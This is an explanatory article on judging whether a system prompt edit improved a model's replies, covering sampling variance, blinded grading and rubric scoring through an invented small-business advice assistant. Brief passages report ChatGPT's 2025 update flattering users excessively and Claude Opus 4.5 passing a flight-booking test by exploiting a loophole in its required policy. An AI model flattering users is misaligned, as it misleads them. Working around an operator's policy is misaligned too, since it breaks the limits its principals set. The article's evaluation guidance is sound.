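# How to tell whether a system prompt revision improved behaviour when there are no correct answers to check against

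## What a system prompt revision changes, and why there is no answer key

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model before any user writes to it. Somebody building an advice assistant for small businesses might use it to tell the model what the product is, who the customers are, what tone to take and which subjects to leave to a lawyer. The model reads these instructions together with the user's messages. Every conversation in the apps for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, starts with a system prompt, which the company updates from time to time to improve the replies, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a developer's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares the developer's instructions to a function in a computer program and the user's message to the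 function's argument. The developer writes the rules once, and they then apply to inputs the developer has never seen.

Revising a prompt changes only the text given to the model. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Changing those requires training, which takes data, computing power and time, whereas a developer can revise a prompt in a minute and undo the revision just as quickly.

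From the outside, a change to the system prompt can be hard to tell apart from a change to the model. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively; Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions users' reports that it had praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to an update of the model, GPT-4o. But Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an OpenAI employee who said the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Both accounts may be true, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists planned fixes to both training techniques and system prompts.

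Developers revise a system prompt with some idea of how the model should behave. A written version of that idea is called a behavioural specification. The system prompt is a short one addressed to the model. OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer, and parts of it are not instructions. It opens with the company's goals, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this preamble does not directly instruct the model. Revisions are hard to judge largely because a model can follow an instruction without achieving the goal it was written to serve.

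### The running example

Take an invented case. A company runs an advice assistant for small businesses. A user explains that her bakery had a very good December and that she will therefore sign a five-year lease on a second shop. The assistant congratulates her and offers a checklist for the opening party, without a word about the other eleven months. The developers have seen several replies like this one, and they add a line to the system prompt:

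> If the user's plan has a serious flaw, say so first.

Version A is the prompt without the line, and version B is the prompt with it. To find out whether B is better, the developers assemble 300 test cases, each a single input or scripted conversation on which they run both versions. (This number, like every figure about this company, is invented.) In 150 cases the user has a flawed plan, in 90 the user has a sound one, and in the other 60 the user asks for something unrelated, such as help wording a reminder about an unpaid invoice.

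A trial is one run of one version on one test case. A grader then scores the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses that word for any scorer, whether a piece of code, a second language model or a person. A person or a model usually grades from a rubric, a set of criteria that the grader can judge as met or not met, such as "the reply names the flaw before anything else". A language model that grades is called a model judge. A regression is a test case that A handled well and B handles badly. An example would be B answering the invoice question with a warning about the user's whole business.

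### How far one sentence reaches

The new line concerns flawed plans, but it may also change the replies in the other 150 cases. The model computes each word of its reply from all the text before it, and no separate mechanism makes it ignore a line that is irrelevant to the request. When a user asks about invoices, for example, the line about flaws may make the reply a little sterner or longer.

In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model and added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task required more, and limited text between tool calls (when the model operates another program) to 25 words. It didn't mention code quality, but in combination with other prompt changes it made the code worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports a 3% drop in one evaluation. The company had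 tested the change for several weeks before release and seen no regressions in the evaluations it was then running. It withdrew the line four days after release.

How widely an instruction spreads depends on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude can generalise from the reason a developer gives for a rule, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends one brief instruction where developers might otherwise list every behaviour by name. By contrast, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that model reads prompts literally and does not extend an instruction from one item to another unless told to. If the bakery assistant runs on a model that generalises, the new line may make it harsh about everything. A more literal model may ignore the line when a user describes a venture without calling it a plan.

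A new line can also conflict with lines already in the prompt. If one of them told the model to open warmly, version B now contains two instructions about the first sentence. Anthropic's staff found such conflicts when they read records of their own use of Claude Code, where a single request could contain contradictory instructions about writing comments. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the fact that standing instructions apply across many requests, so they cannot be as specific as a prompt for one task, and a firm rule will be wrong for some of those requests. Anthropic ended up deleting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations would hardly register a change in tone, so the deleted lines may have had some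 effect. Rereading a line cannot show whether it has a much larger effect than its wording suggests or no measurable effect at all.

### Every input has a range of replies

Even with the prompt fixed, a model does not give the same reply every time. It assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers can reduce this randomness in many models by lowering a setting called temperature, but some of the strongest current models do not accept that setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and Anthropic gives the same instruction for Claude Fable 5.2.

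Suppose the developers run the bakery case ten times with each version. Under A, three replies mention that December is not a typical month; under B, eight do. (These counts are invented.) Each version, then, has some probability of producing a good reply to a given input. Write a(x) for that probability under version A on input x, b(x) for the same under version B, and w(x) for the share of real requests that are like x. The quality of each version is a weighted average over all inputs:

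Q(A) = Σ w(x) · a(x)

Q(B) = Σ w(x) · b(x)

"B is better" means that Q(B) is larger than Q(A). That is a claim about many inputs and many trials, and one excellent reply to the bakery owner is a single draw from one term of the sum. The formula crudely counts all bad replies as equally bad, although a reply that encourages somebody to sign a ruinous lease does more damage than a stiff reply about invoices. A developer can account for this by weighting the inputs by harm as well as by frequency. The formula also assumes that somebody can say which replies are good.

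### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

Ground truth is a known correct answer or label that an output can be checked against. Some tasks have one. If a user asks for a company's third-quarter revenue, the figure is on record, and if a programmer asks for a code repair, the tests pass or fail. Even then, the check itself can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…", the sort of mistake everyone recognises once it is pointed out. After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, the score was 95%.

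Software can check parts of other tasks. It can count the words in a reply, confirm that the reply has the required format, or look in a database to see whether the model issued a refund. It is much harder for software to judge whether the apology that came with the refund was gracious. Developers tend to test what is easy to check and treat the result as a measure of the whole reply. In the bakery case, a program could look for "risk" or "however" in the first sentence, and version B would score well whether or not the risk was real.

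Other tasks require judgment, and competent people may disagree about them. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of an application that writes company mottos, where no single punchy motto is correct. Candour, tone and sensible refusals also require judgment, as does most of what the developers hope to get from their new line. For example, one accountant may immediately call a five-year lease after one good December a serious flaw, while another, who knows the street and thinks the rent is low, considers the risk ordinary. No reference book will prove either of them wrong. Anthropic describes the same problem with research reports, where experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

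Both accountants would still reject a reply that only congratulates the baker, or one that makes up a law against second shops. They disagree about the replies in between, which include many real ones. Even within a single reply, we can check whether the yearly rent is added up correctly and whether the length is within the limit, but the accountants have to judge whether the advice was wise.

### Obeying the line and serving the user

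Whether version B follows the new line seems easier to check than whether B is better than version A, but B can follow the line and still give worse advice. Suppose the line tells the model to open with any serious flaw in a user's plan, and a florist wants to offer weekly flowers to offices. She has six signed customers and needs no new equipment, so her plan is sound and the line should not apply. But the line relies on the model to classify flaws as serious, and version B puts the risk that customers might cancel in that category and opens with it. A grader who checks only whether the reply puts the flaw first will pass it, even though version A would have given the florist better advice.

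Developers often tell a model reviewing code to "be conservative" or to report only severe problems. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 may follow such instructions more faithfully than earlier models did. It investigates the code just as thoroughly and finds the bugs, but leaves out those it judges to fall below the requested threshold. A larger share of what it reports is typically real, but it can report fewer of the real bugs, which leaves a developer who wanted to catch bugs worse off. Anthropic suggests asking instead for every finding, with a confidence level and estimated severity, and filtering the results afterwards.

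A reply can also break a rule and serve the user better. In a test about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. It failed the test as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might disagree, and developers have to decide whose interests define "better". For the baker, the best reply might begin by asking what the shop's sales were in February. That would break the literal wording of the new line, because the reply wouldn't start with a flaw.

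So the developers need two separate grades, one for whether B followed the line and one for whether the user got better help. The two grades also help them choose the next edit. If B ignores the line, clearer wording may be enough. If B follows it and the advice gets worse, they asked for the wrong thing, and stronger wording would make the advice even worse.

### Three questions for any test

The 300 test cases may not resemble real use. Half of them are flawed plans, because such plans prompted the revision, and real users may bring far fewer. The figures below are invented.

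| Kind of request | Good replies, version A | Good replies, version B | Share of test cases | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan | 40% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Sound plan | 90% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Unrelated request | 95% | 95% | 20% | 60% |

B leads by 80% to 66% on the test cases but trails by 86% to 88% on real requests. Every grade in the table could be correct and the result would still reverse, because the weights w(x) in the test differed from those in real use. Accepting a two-point drop might be reasonable if the flawed plans involve people's savings, but the developers can only make that choice if they know about the drop.

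The grade may not track what people want. It may measure obedience instead of benefit. A model judge may prefer longer replies whatever they contain, and a tired human grader may pass anything that sounds stern enough. The developers would then see B's score rise while its advice stayed the same.

A result may not hold on new inputs, because people who read a test case while editing a prompt tend to word the prompt to suit it. The developers therefore read only 100 of their cases as they work and keep 200 unseen for the final comparison. Changing the model can also undo a result. OpenAI recommends that developers tie a finished application to one dated version of a model, since even versions within the same family can respond differently to a prompt. Its newer GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, and OpenAI advises anyone moving to it to review instructions such as "be concise".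 The line about serious flaws could also become unnecessary if the assistant's next model mentions the other eleven months without being told.

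## Why a few good-looking outputs are weak evidence

Many developers revise a system prompt one complaint at a time. When a user complains about a reply, the developer adds a line to the prompt, sends the user's message again, sees a better reply and turns to the next complaint. Anthropic describes this cycle among teams that have no systematic tests, which reproduce each problem by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has got worse. The process takes almost no effort and feels like testing, which is probably why developers keep doing it.

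The bakery assistant's developers might work like this too. A caterer tells the assistant that the first wedding she catered went well and that she will now buy a second van on credit. Using version A, the assistant wishes her luck. The developers add their line about serious flaws and send her message again, and the new reply opens by pointing out that she has no other bookings. That reply is good, and the developers could easily conclude that the new line produced it.

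### What a clean rerun is worth

Suppose the assistant misses the flaw in the caterer's plan in 30% of its replies, and the new line makes no difference. The rerun has a 70% chance of looking like a fix. A developer who gets a bad reply will usually reword the line and try again, and he will keep the first wording that gets a good reply. If he tries up to three wordings, all equally useless, the chance that one of them appears to work is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

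A clean rerun is still weak evidence that the line works. If a developer thinks the line is equally likely to be useless or a complete cure, one clean rerun should raise his probability of a cure from 50% to about 59%. This is because a complete cure would always give a clean rerun and a useless line would give one 70% of the time, which makes the probability of a cure 1 / (1 + 0.7). A rerun can also make a useful line look useless. If the line cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the rerun will still fail one time in ten, and he may throw the line away.

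More reruns help, but only slowly when failures are rare. If a case fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below gives the number of clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5%, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

| True failure rate | Chance of 1 clean run | Chance of 3 in a row | Chance of 10 in a row | Clean runs to show the rate is lower |
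|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

So a developer who wants to show that the caterer's case now fails less than 5% of the time must run it 59 times without a failure. If one run fails, he needs 93 runs in total. Either result would apply only to that one message from one caterer.

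The caterer's case was also likely to improve without any edit, because the developers only looked at it after it had failed. Imagine 100 cases that each fail 30% of the time. About 30 fail on Monday. If the developers rerun those 30 on Tuesday with the same prompt, about 21 will pass. If somebody had made an edit on Monday night that had no effect, it would still seem to have fixed those 21 cases. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The simplest protection is to rerun version A alongside version B.

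Turning down the temperature does not remove the problem. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times, with the temperature set to 0, where a model should always choose the most likely continuation. GPT-4o still answered almost 18% of the questions correctly in most attempts but not all. Someone who tried one of those questions only once could have concluded either that the model could answer it or that it couldn't.

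### Who complains

Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and adds that users rarely explain what went wrong. The bakery assistant's developers will therefore hear about some kinds of bad reply much more often than others. A baker who signed a ruinous lease may complain angrily. The florist who got a needless warning about cancellations can't tell that it was needless, so she may thank the assistant and drop a good plan. Users also rarely write in about ordinary, correct answers, such as one about an invoice.

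The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In 1,000 real requests, with the invented shares and success rates from the earlier comparison, version A gives 60 bad replies to people with flawed plans and 30 to people with sound ones. Version B gives 20 and 90. Both also give 30 bad replies to unrelated requests, which we can leave out of the complaint counts because they don't change. Suppose that one in five people complains after a bad reply about a flawed plan, but only one in thirty after a bad reply about a sound plan. Complaints from these two groups fall from 13 to 7, while the total number of bad replies, including those to unrelated requests, rises from 120 to 140. Developers who relied on complaints would conclude that the revision had improved the assistant when it had made it worse.

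Rerunning the cases that people complained about repeats the bias, because every one of those cases calls for more warnings. Anthropic gives a similar example from web search, where developers who test only whether a model searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Each round of complaints also tends to add another line to the prompt. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) notes that instruction files for programming tools grow through small additions of this kind.

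Developers also select which outputs to show. Someone who runs version B five times and pastes one reply into the team chat is unlikely to choose the worst one.

### Knowing which reply is new

Suppose a developer is judging whether this reply to the baker names the flaw: "Congratulations on a great December! Before you sign, it may be worth checking how the other months compare." He may read the second sentence as a tactful warning if he knows it came from version B, but as a disclaimer attached to a compliment if he thinks it came from version A. Either reading is defensible, but the choice between them should not depend on which prompt produced the reply.

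Blinding prevents this by hiding from the grader which version produced each reply. A colleague or a short script collects replies from both versions, removes the labels, shuffles the replies and keeps a key to which is which. The grader marks every reply against a criterion the team wrote down beforehand, and nobody looks at the key until the marking is finished. If the grader compares replies in pairs, the order within each pair should also be random.

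Removing the labels may not be enough, because the grader may recognise version B's replies by their stern first sentences. The team can check by asking her to guess the version each time. If she is right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. It helps to use a grader who does not know the purpose of the edit. She may still notice that some replies are sterner, but she won't know which sort the developers hope to see. The script can also include some pairs in which both replies came from version A. The grader will often have good reason to prefer one of them, because replies to the same prompt vary. Her preferences in those pairs show how large a difference can appear when nobody has changed the prompt.

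### Prompting folklore under test

Beliefs about prompting often spread from one striking reply posted online. Researchers have since tested several of these beliefs, mostly on tasks with an answer key.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that rude prompts improve accuracy. GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when they opened with very rude sentences and 80.8% when they opened with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, repeated the experiment with ten runs and got 82.6% against 82.2%.

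They then used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and added threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
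| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered accuracy on three models and raised it slightly on the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who tried a threat only on Gemini might conclude that threats work, then lose eleven points of accuracy by using them on GPT-5-nano. For most of the models, the significance tests compare repeated runs on the same questions, so they show that a difference is stable on those questions but are weaker evidence that it would hold on new ones.

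*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested politeness on three other models with 1,446 questions from six subjects. Of its 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant, and about three would be by chance if tone had no effect. All four favoured a neutral prompt, three times over a very rude one and once over a very polite one. I would not change a prompt because of these results, but they certainly don't support insulting the model.

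Testing on a single case can mislead even when the test is repeated many times. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other wording. With 100 attempts per wording, differences that large are not due to chance. Yet they almost cancelled out over all 198 questions. Two developers who had each thoroughly tested one of these two questions would have reached opposite conclusions about which wording was better. Each would have been right about the question they tested but wrong about the wording in general. The caterer's developers could make the same mistake even if they reran her message 59 times.

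Tests of coding agents, which are models that read and change a software project by themselves, give more direct evidence about system prompts, because many of these agents begin by reading a file of standing instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) says that controlled studies of such files report mixed effects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 300 tasks from an established benchmark and 138 from projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files that the agents had written for themselves lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by 20% or more.

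The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. A developer who watched a few sessions would have seen an agent following the file's instructions, and would probably have decided that the file was helping.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, ran something close to a placebo test. They gave Claude Code 58 programming tasks that it solved on some attempts but not on others. It solved 50.0% of them with no rules, 63.8% with rules they had chosen carefully, and also 63.8% with rule files drawn at random from public projects. The researchers suggest that the presence of instructions, whatever their content, makes the agent work more carefully.

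However, their baseline is uncertain. In another of their experiments on the same 58 tasks, the agent with zero rules solved 60.3%, which would shrink the gain from 14 points to less than four. All seven kinds of rule file beat the original baseline, and Zhang and colleagues treat this as modest evidence of a real effect. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, they would all look good.

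Small experiments can also miss real effects. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that instruction files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. But the experiment used at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri's simulations suggest that one that size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% probability would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

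The choice of task can easily hide or imitate the effect of an edit. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. Over 1,650 sessions, the experiment varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these made a detectable difference, although people give a lot of advice about them. Compliance did differ by 26 points between two of the programming tasks. A developer who shortened the file and then tried a different task could have seen a large improvement because of the task. The instruction was very simple, though, and position might matter more for a subtler one.

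Some edits have effects that anyone could spot in a few runs. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), researchers wanted agents to use one convention when extending programs whose existing code all followed the opposite one. Without guidance, the agents used the intended convention in 0 of 60 trials. With a written rule, they used it, in working code, in 59 of 60. A single success would have been strong evidence here, because the agents practically never used that convention without the rule. The caterer's good reply, by contrast, had a 70% chance of appearing without the new line. A good reply is weaker evidence the more often version A would have produced one too, and the developers can find out how often only by running version A several times.

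### Differences that come from the grading

Even a repeatable difference between two prompts may come more from the grader than from the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when a rigid automatic method graded it by the probabilities it assigned to the listed options. When a model judge instead compared the meaning of each reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. On mathematics problems, where the automatic grader already recognised equivalent expressions, the wording made little difference under either method.

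People who checked a sample of the answers agreed closely with the judge. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, which fits Meincke and colleagues' finding that results on individual questions vary much more than averages do.

These results do not mean that system prompt edits have little effect. The 12 templates all asked for the same thing in different words, whereas the line about serious flaws asks for a different reply. The judge also had an answer key, which the bakery assistant's developers lack. But they could easily make the same kind of error if they relied on a program that looks for "risk" in the first sentence. Suppose version A's reply congratulates the baker and mentions the risk in its second sentence, and version B's reply swaps the two sentences. The score goes from fail to pass,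 although the advice is the same. The developers could discover this in a few minutes by reading the version A replies that were marked as failures.

### What one example can establish

Reading individual replies is still useful, because one bad reply proves that a failure is possible. If version B tells the baker about a law against second shops, and no such law exists, then version B can invent laws, however many good replies it also gives. But that one reply doesn't show how often this happens, or that the new line is responsible, since version A may invent laws just as often.

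An example can also suggest a criterion that nobody had thought of. Before the caterer wrote in, the developers might have asked only whether replies were honest. Now a grader can check whether the reply mentions the missing bookings before it discusses the van. Anthropic recommends starting a set of tests with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes to a system often have effects large enough to see in a small sample. That advice suits a new product better than a mature one, where the remaining improvements are smaller.

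Reading individual examples can expose faults in the tests themselves. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks whose instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only attempts that exceeded it. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. An average score would hide this problem, but anyone who read a failed attempt alongside its instructions had a good chance of noticing it. Similarly, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off, although its scores looked good.

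A doubtful anecdote can still inspire a proper experiment. After a social media post suggested that models answer better when the user promises a tip, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the idea under five conditions, from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000. Researchers could then see whether performance changed with the amount, which a single impressive reply could not have shown.

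A good reply from version B is much weaker evidence than a bad one. It shows that version B can produce such a reply, but version A may have been able to as well. It does not show that B does so more often, that the new line is the cause, or that the florist is no worse off. A bad reply can justify action before anyone has measured how common such replies are. If version B tells a user to stop paying her staff's payroll taxes, the developers should return to version A the same day and measure how often it happens later.

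## Writing down what counts as better: criteria and rubrics

The developers want the assistant to be more candid, which could mean mentioning the flaw in the baker's plan, mentioning it first, calling it serious, or advising her not to sign. A reply can do some of these and not others, so two people counting candid replies may reach different totals without either making a mistake. Anthropic recommends test cases on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments.

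The developers should write their criteria before anyone reads version B's replies. Somebody who has just read fifty stern openings may write "The reply opens with a direct warning", a description of version B that B is bound to satisfy. Reading version A's replies doesn't carry this risk, and it is useful because those replies prompted the complaint. It also helps to imagine a reply that follows the new line in the prompt but is still bad. It might invent a flaw, insult the user, or lecture her without answering her question.

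The bakery team ends up with five criteria (the points are invented).

| Criterion | Applies to | Points if true |
|---|---|---|
| The reply names the serious flaw listed in the case notes. | Flawed plans | +5 |
| The reply explains how the flaw listed in the case notes could harm the business. | Flawed plans | +3 |
| The reply warns of a serious flaw for which the user's message gives no grounds. | All cases | −8 |
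| The reply contains no insult, sarcasm or remark about the user's competence. | All cases | +4 |
| The reply answers the question the user asked. | All cases | +4 |

Whoever writes a test case also writes its notes. For the baker's case, they might write, "The sales figures cover only December." The grader then doesn't have to decide whether a five-year lease is a serious risk. The accountants can settle that question once, when they write the case, instead of every time somebody grades a reply.

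No criterion gives points for putting the flaw first, because the team grades obedience to the new line separately.

The second criterion repeats the words "listed in the case notes" so that it makes sense on its own. *Rubricon* (2026) advises that criteria never refer to one another, since a phrase like "not listed above" loses its meaning if the list is reordered. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) recommends describing what is in the text instead of what should be there. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives instructions for deliberately spoiling good criteria, which also serve as a list of mistakes to avoid. One is to add a paraphrase of an existing criterion, so that the same behaviour counts twice. Another is to replace the real requirement with something easy to fake, such as a keyword, a minimum length or a hedging phrase.

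### Choosing the form of the rubric

A yes/no criterion for civility treats a curt reply and a polite one alike. A scale can separate them if graders use the numbers in the same way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scores from 12 people and six models, and found that the two groups agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that five points were modestly more reliable than three, but that seven brought no consistent gain. Describing each level in words probably matters more than the number of levels. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) describes the levels of conversational quality for a health assistant. An overtly judgmental reply gets the lowest score, and each higher level includes the requirements of those below it. The bakery team keeps yes/no criteria because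 it mainly wants to know how often the assistant is rude.

Splitting quality into separate criteria doesn't automatically make grading more reliable. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's grades with human experts' grades on how well replies followed instructions. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when two graders rank the replies identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

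| How GPT-4o graded | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 |
| Yes/no questions, each asked separately | 0.464 |
| Yes/no questions, all asked at once | 0.167 |

GPT-4o answered "yes" too readily when given all the questions at once. Huynh and colleagues also suggest that a simple share of "yes" answers ignores that some parts of an instruction matter more than others. On essays, judging each criterion separately had mixed results and helped most where the overall rubric was complicated. Developers comparing two prompts still have a good reason to have the grader judge each criterion separately, because an overall score would not show what the new line had changed.

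The same rubric can serve every test case, or each case can have its own. General criteria take little work to write and allow comparisons across cases, but they can miss what matters in a particular case. Criteria written around one good reply can be too narrow. For example, "mentions February" would fail a reply that asked about August. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a set of medical consultations, physicians removed or revised criteria that were too closely tied to the original doctor's answer. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches, using four shared criteria for research reports, such as readability, with case-specific ones beneath them. The bakery rubric also combines them, since its wording is general and the case notes are specific.

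Points weight each criterion by how much it matters. In QUEST, a model assigned the weights, and the researchers averaged three attempts because single attempts were less stable. A small team could have each member propose weights independently, then average the results. Minor criteria added for completeness may add more noise than information. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that two model judges gave the same verdict on 74% of "nice-to-have" criteria and about 81% of the more important ones.

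Some faults are so bad that a reply should fail whatever its merits. If a reply invents a law against second shops, for example, the team may want to fail it however politely it answers the question. A criterion of this kind is a veto. Making every criterion a veto would be harsh, because a version that met each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of the time. It would also hide progress, and Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Among current health benchmarks, HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench requires a model to pass every checkpoint in a case, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

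### Scoring one reply

Write w for the points attached to a criterion, and let z be 1 if the criterion is true of the reply and 0 if it isn't. The score is

score = Σ w·z ÷ (sum of the positive points that apply)

Suppose the baker's message says that the rent is fixed for five years and asks what she should negotiate with the landlord. Version B replies (in an invented example):

> Your figures cover one December, and you would owe rent in the other eleven months too. Any competent owner would have noticed that. The landlord could also double the rent next year. Ask for a right to leave after twelve months.

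The reply names the flaw (+5), explains the harm (+3) and answers the question (+4). It gets nothing for civility because of the second sentence, and loses 8 points for the rent increase, which the lease rules out. Its total is 4 out of a possible 16 points, or 25%. Without the sentence about the landlord, it would have scored 75%.

The same fault lowers the percentage score more in a case with fewer positive points. If version B answers the florist politely but warns her about a flaw her plan doesn't have, it gets 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 out of 8. A false warning takes 50 percentage points off a reply about a flawed plan and 100 off a reply about a sound one. The team may well want this difference, but it should notice it before settling on the weights.

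This formula comes from HealthBench, a collection of medical test conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, whose criteria carry between −10 and +10 points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a clinician whose haemophilia patient is still bleeding after treatment. A reply earns 10 points for saying within its first two sentences to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency care. It earns another 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses. The example reply mentioned fluids but met neither of the other positive criteria, so it scored −3 out of 25. Saying to call for help at once would have raised its total by 20 points, because it would have earned 10 and avoided losing 10. Wording one requirement both positively and negatively roughly doubles its weight, which is sensible for a bleeding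 patient but is something a team should be aware of when writing its own criteria.

When replies can score below zero, the overall score depends on whether negative scores are raised to zero before or after averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows HealthBench in averaging all the scores first, then raising a negative average to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues' procedure raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If two replies score −50% and 80%, averaging first gives 15%, and the other order gives 40%. Averaging first is better for a team worried about harmful replies, because the other order gives a harmful reply the same score as a useless one.

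### What the total hides

Suppose the developers grade both versions on the 50 flawed plans in the development set. Neither version invents a flaw in any of them, and the other hypothetical results are as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the flaw | 5 | 40% | 80% |
| Explains the harm | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Answers the question | 4 | 90% | 86% |
| Stays civil | 4 | 98% | 60% |
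| **Total score** | **16** | **65%** | **75%** |

Version B of the prompt has a total score ten points higher than version A's, but two in five of its replies are rude. Someone who saw only the totals would probably release version B and learn about the rudeness from customers.

The result also depends on the weights. If civility were worth 8 points instead of 4, the versions would tie, and if it were worth 12, version A would win by 76% to 70%. The developers can't determine the right weight by experiment. They should settle the weights before they see the results, report every row along with the total, and check whether the winner changes under other weights a reasonable colleague might choose. Here the rows also suggest that keeping the new line and adding a few words about tone would be better than either version.

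### How far experts agree

HealthBench is a large-scale example of rubric writing. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Many of the criteria describe content to avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, counted 12,218 such criteria out of 41,180.

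For their own Chinese benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write 30 yes/no criteria for each of 2,500 cases. In a pilot, shorter lists had missed important content and longer ones had included minor details. Each case took 8 to 16 hours of a physician's time, and about 42% of the criteria appeared in only one case. Physicians also wrote replies to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these replies met about 34% of the criteria. The 11 models in the study met between 40% and 52%. GPT-5.1 graded the models' replies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but I doubt that all 11 models gave better advice than the doctors. A list of 30 things to mention probably favours replies that cover a lot. To correct for this, HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and *MedRealMM* includes length limits among its criteria. In the bakery rubric, a reply that lists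 twelve possible risks would probably include the right one, so the penalty for groundless warnings has to offset that advantage.

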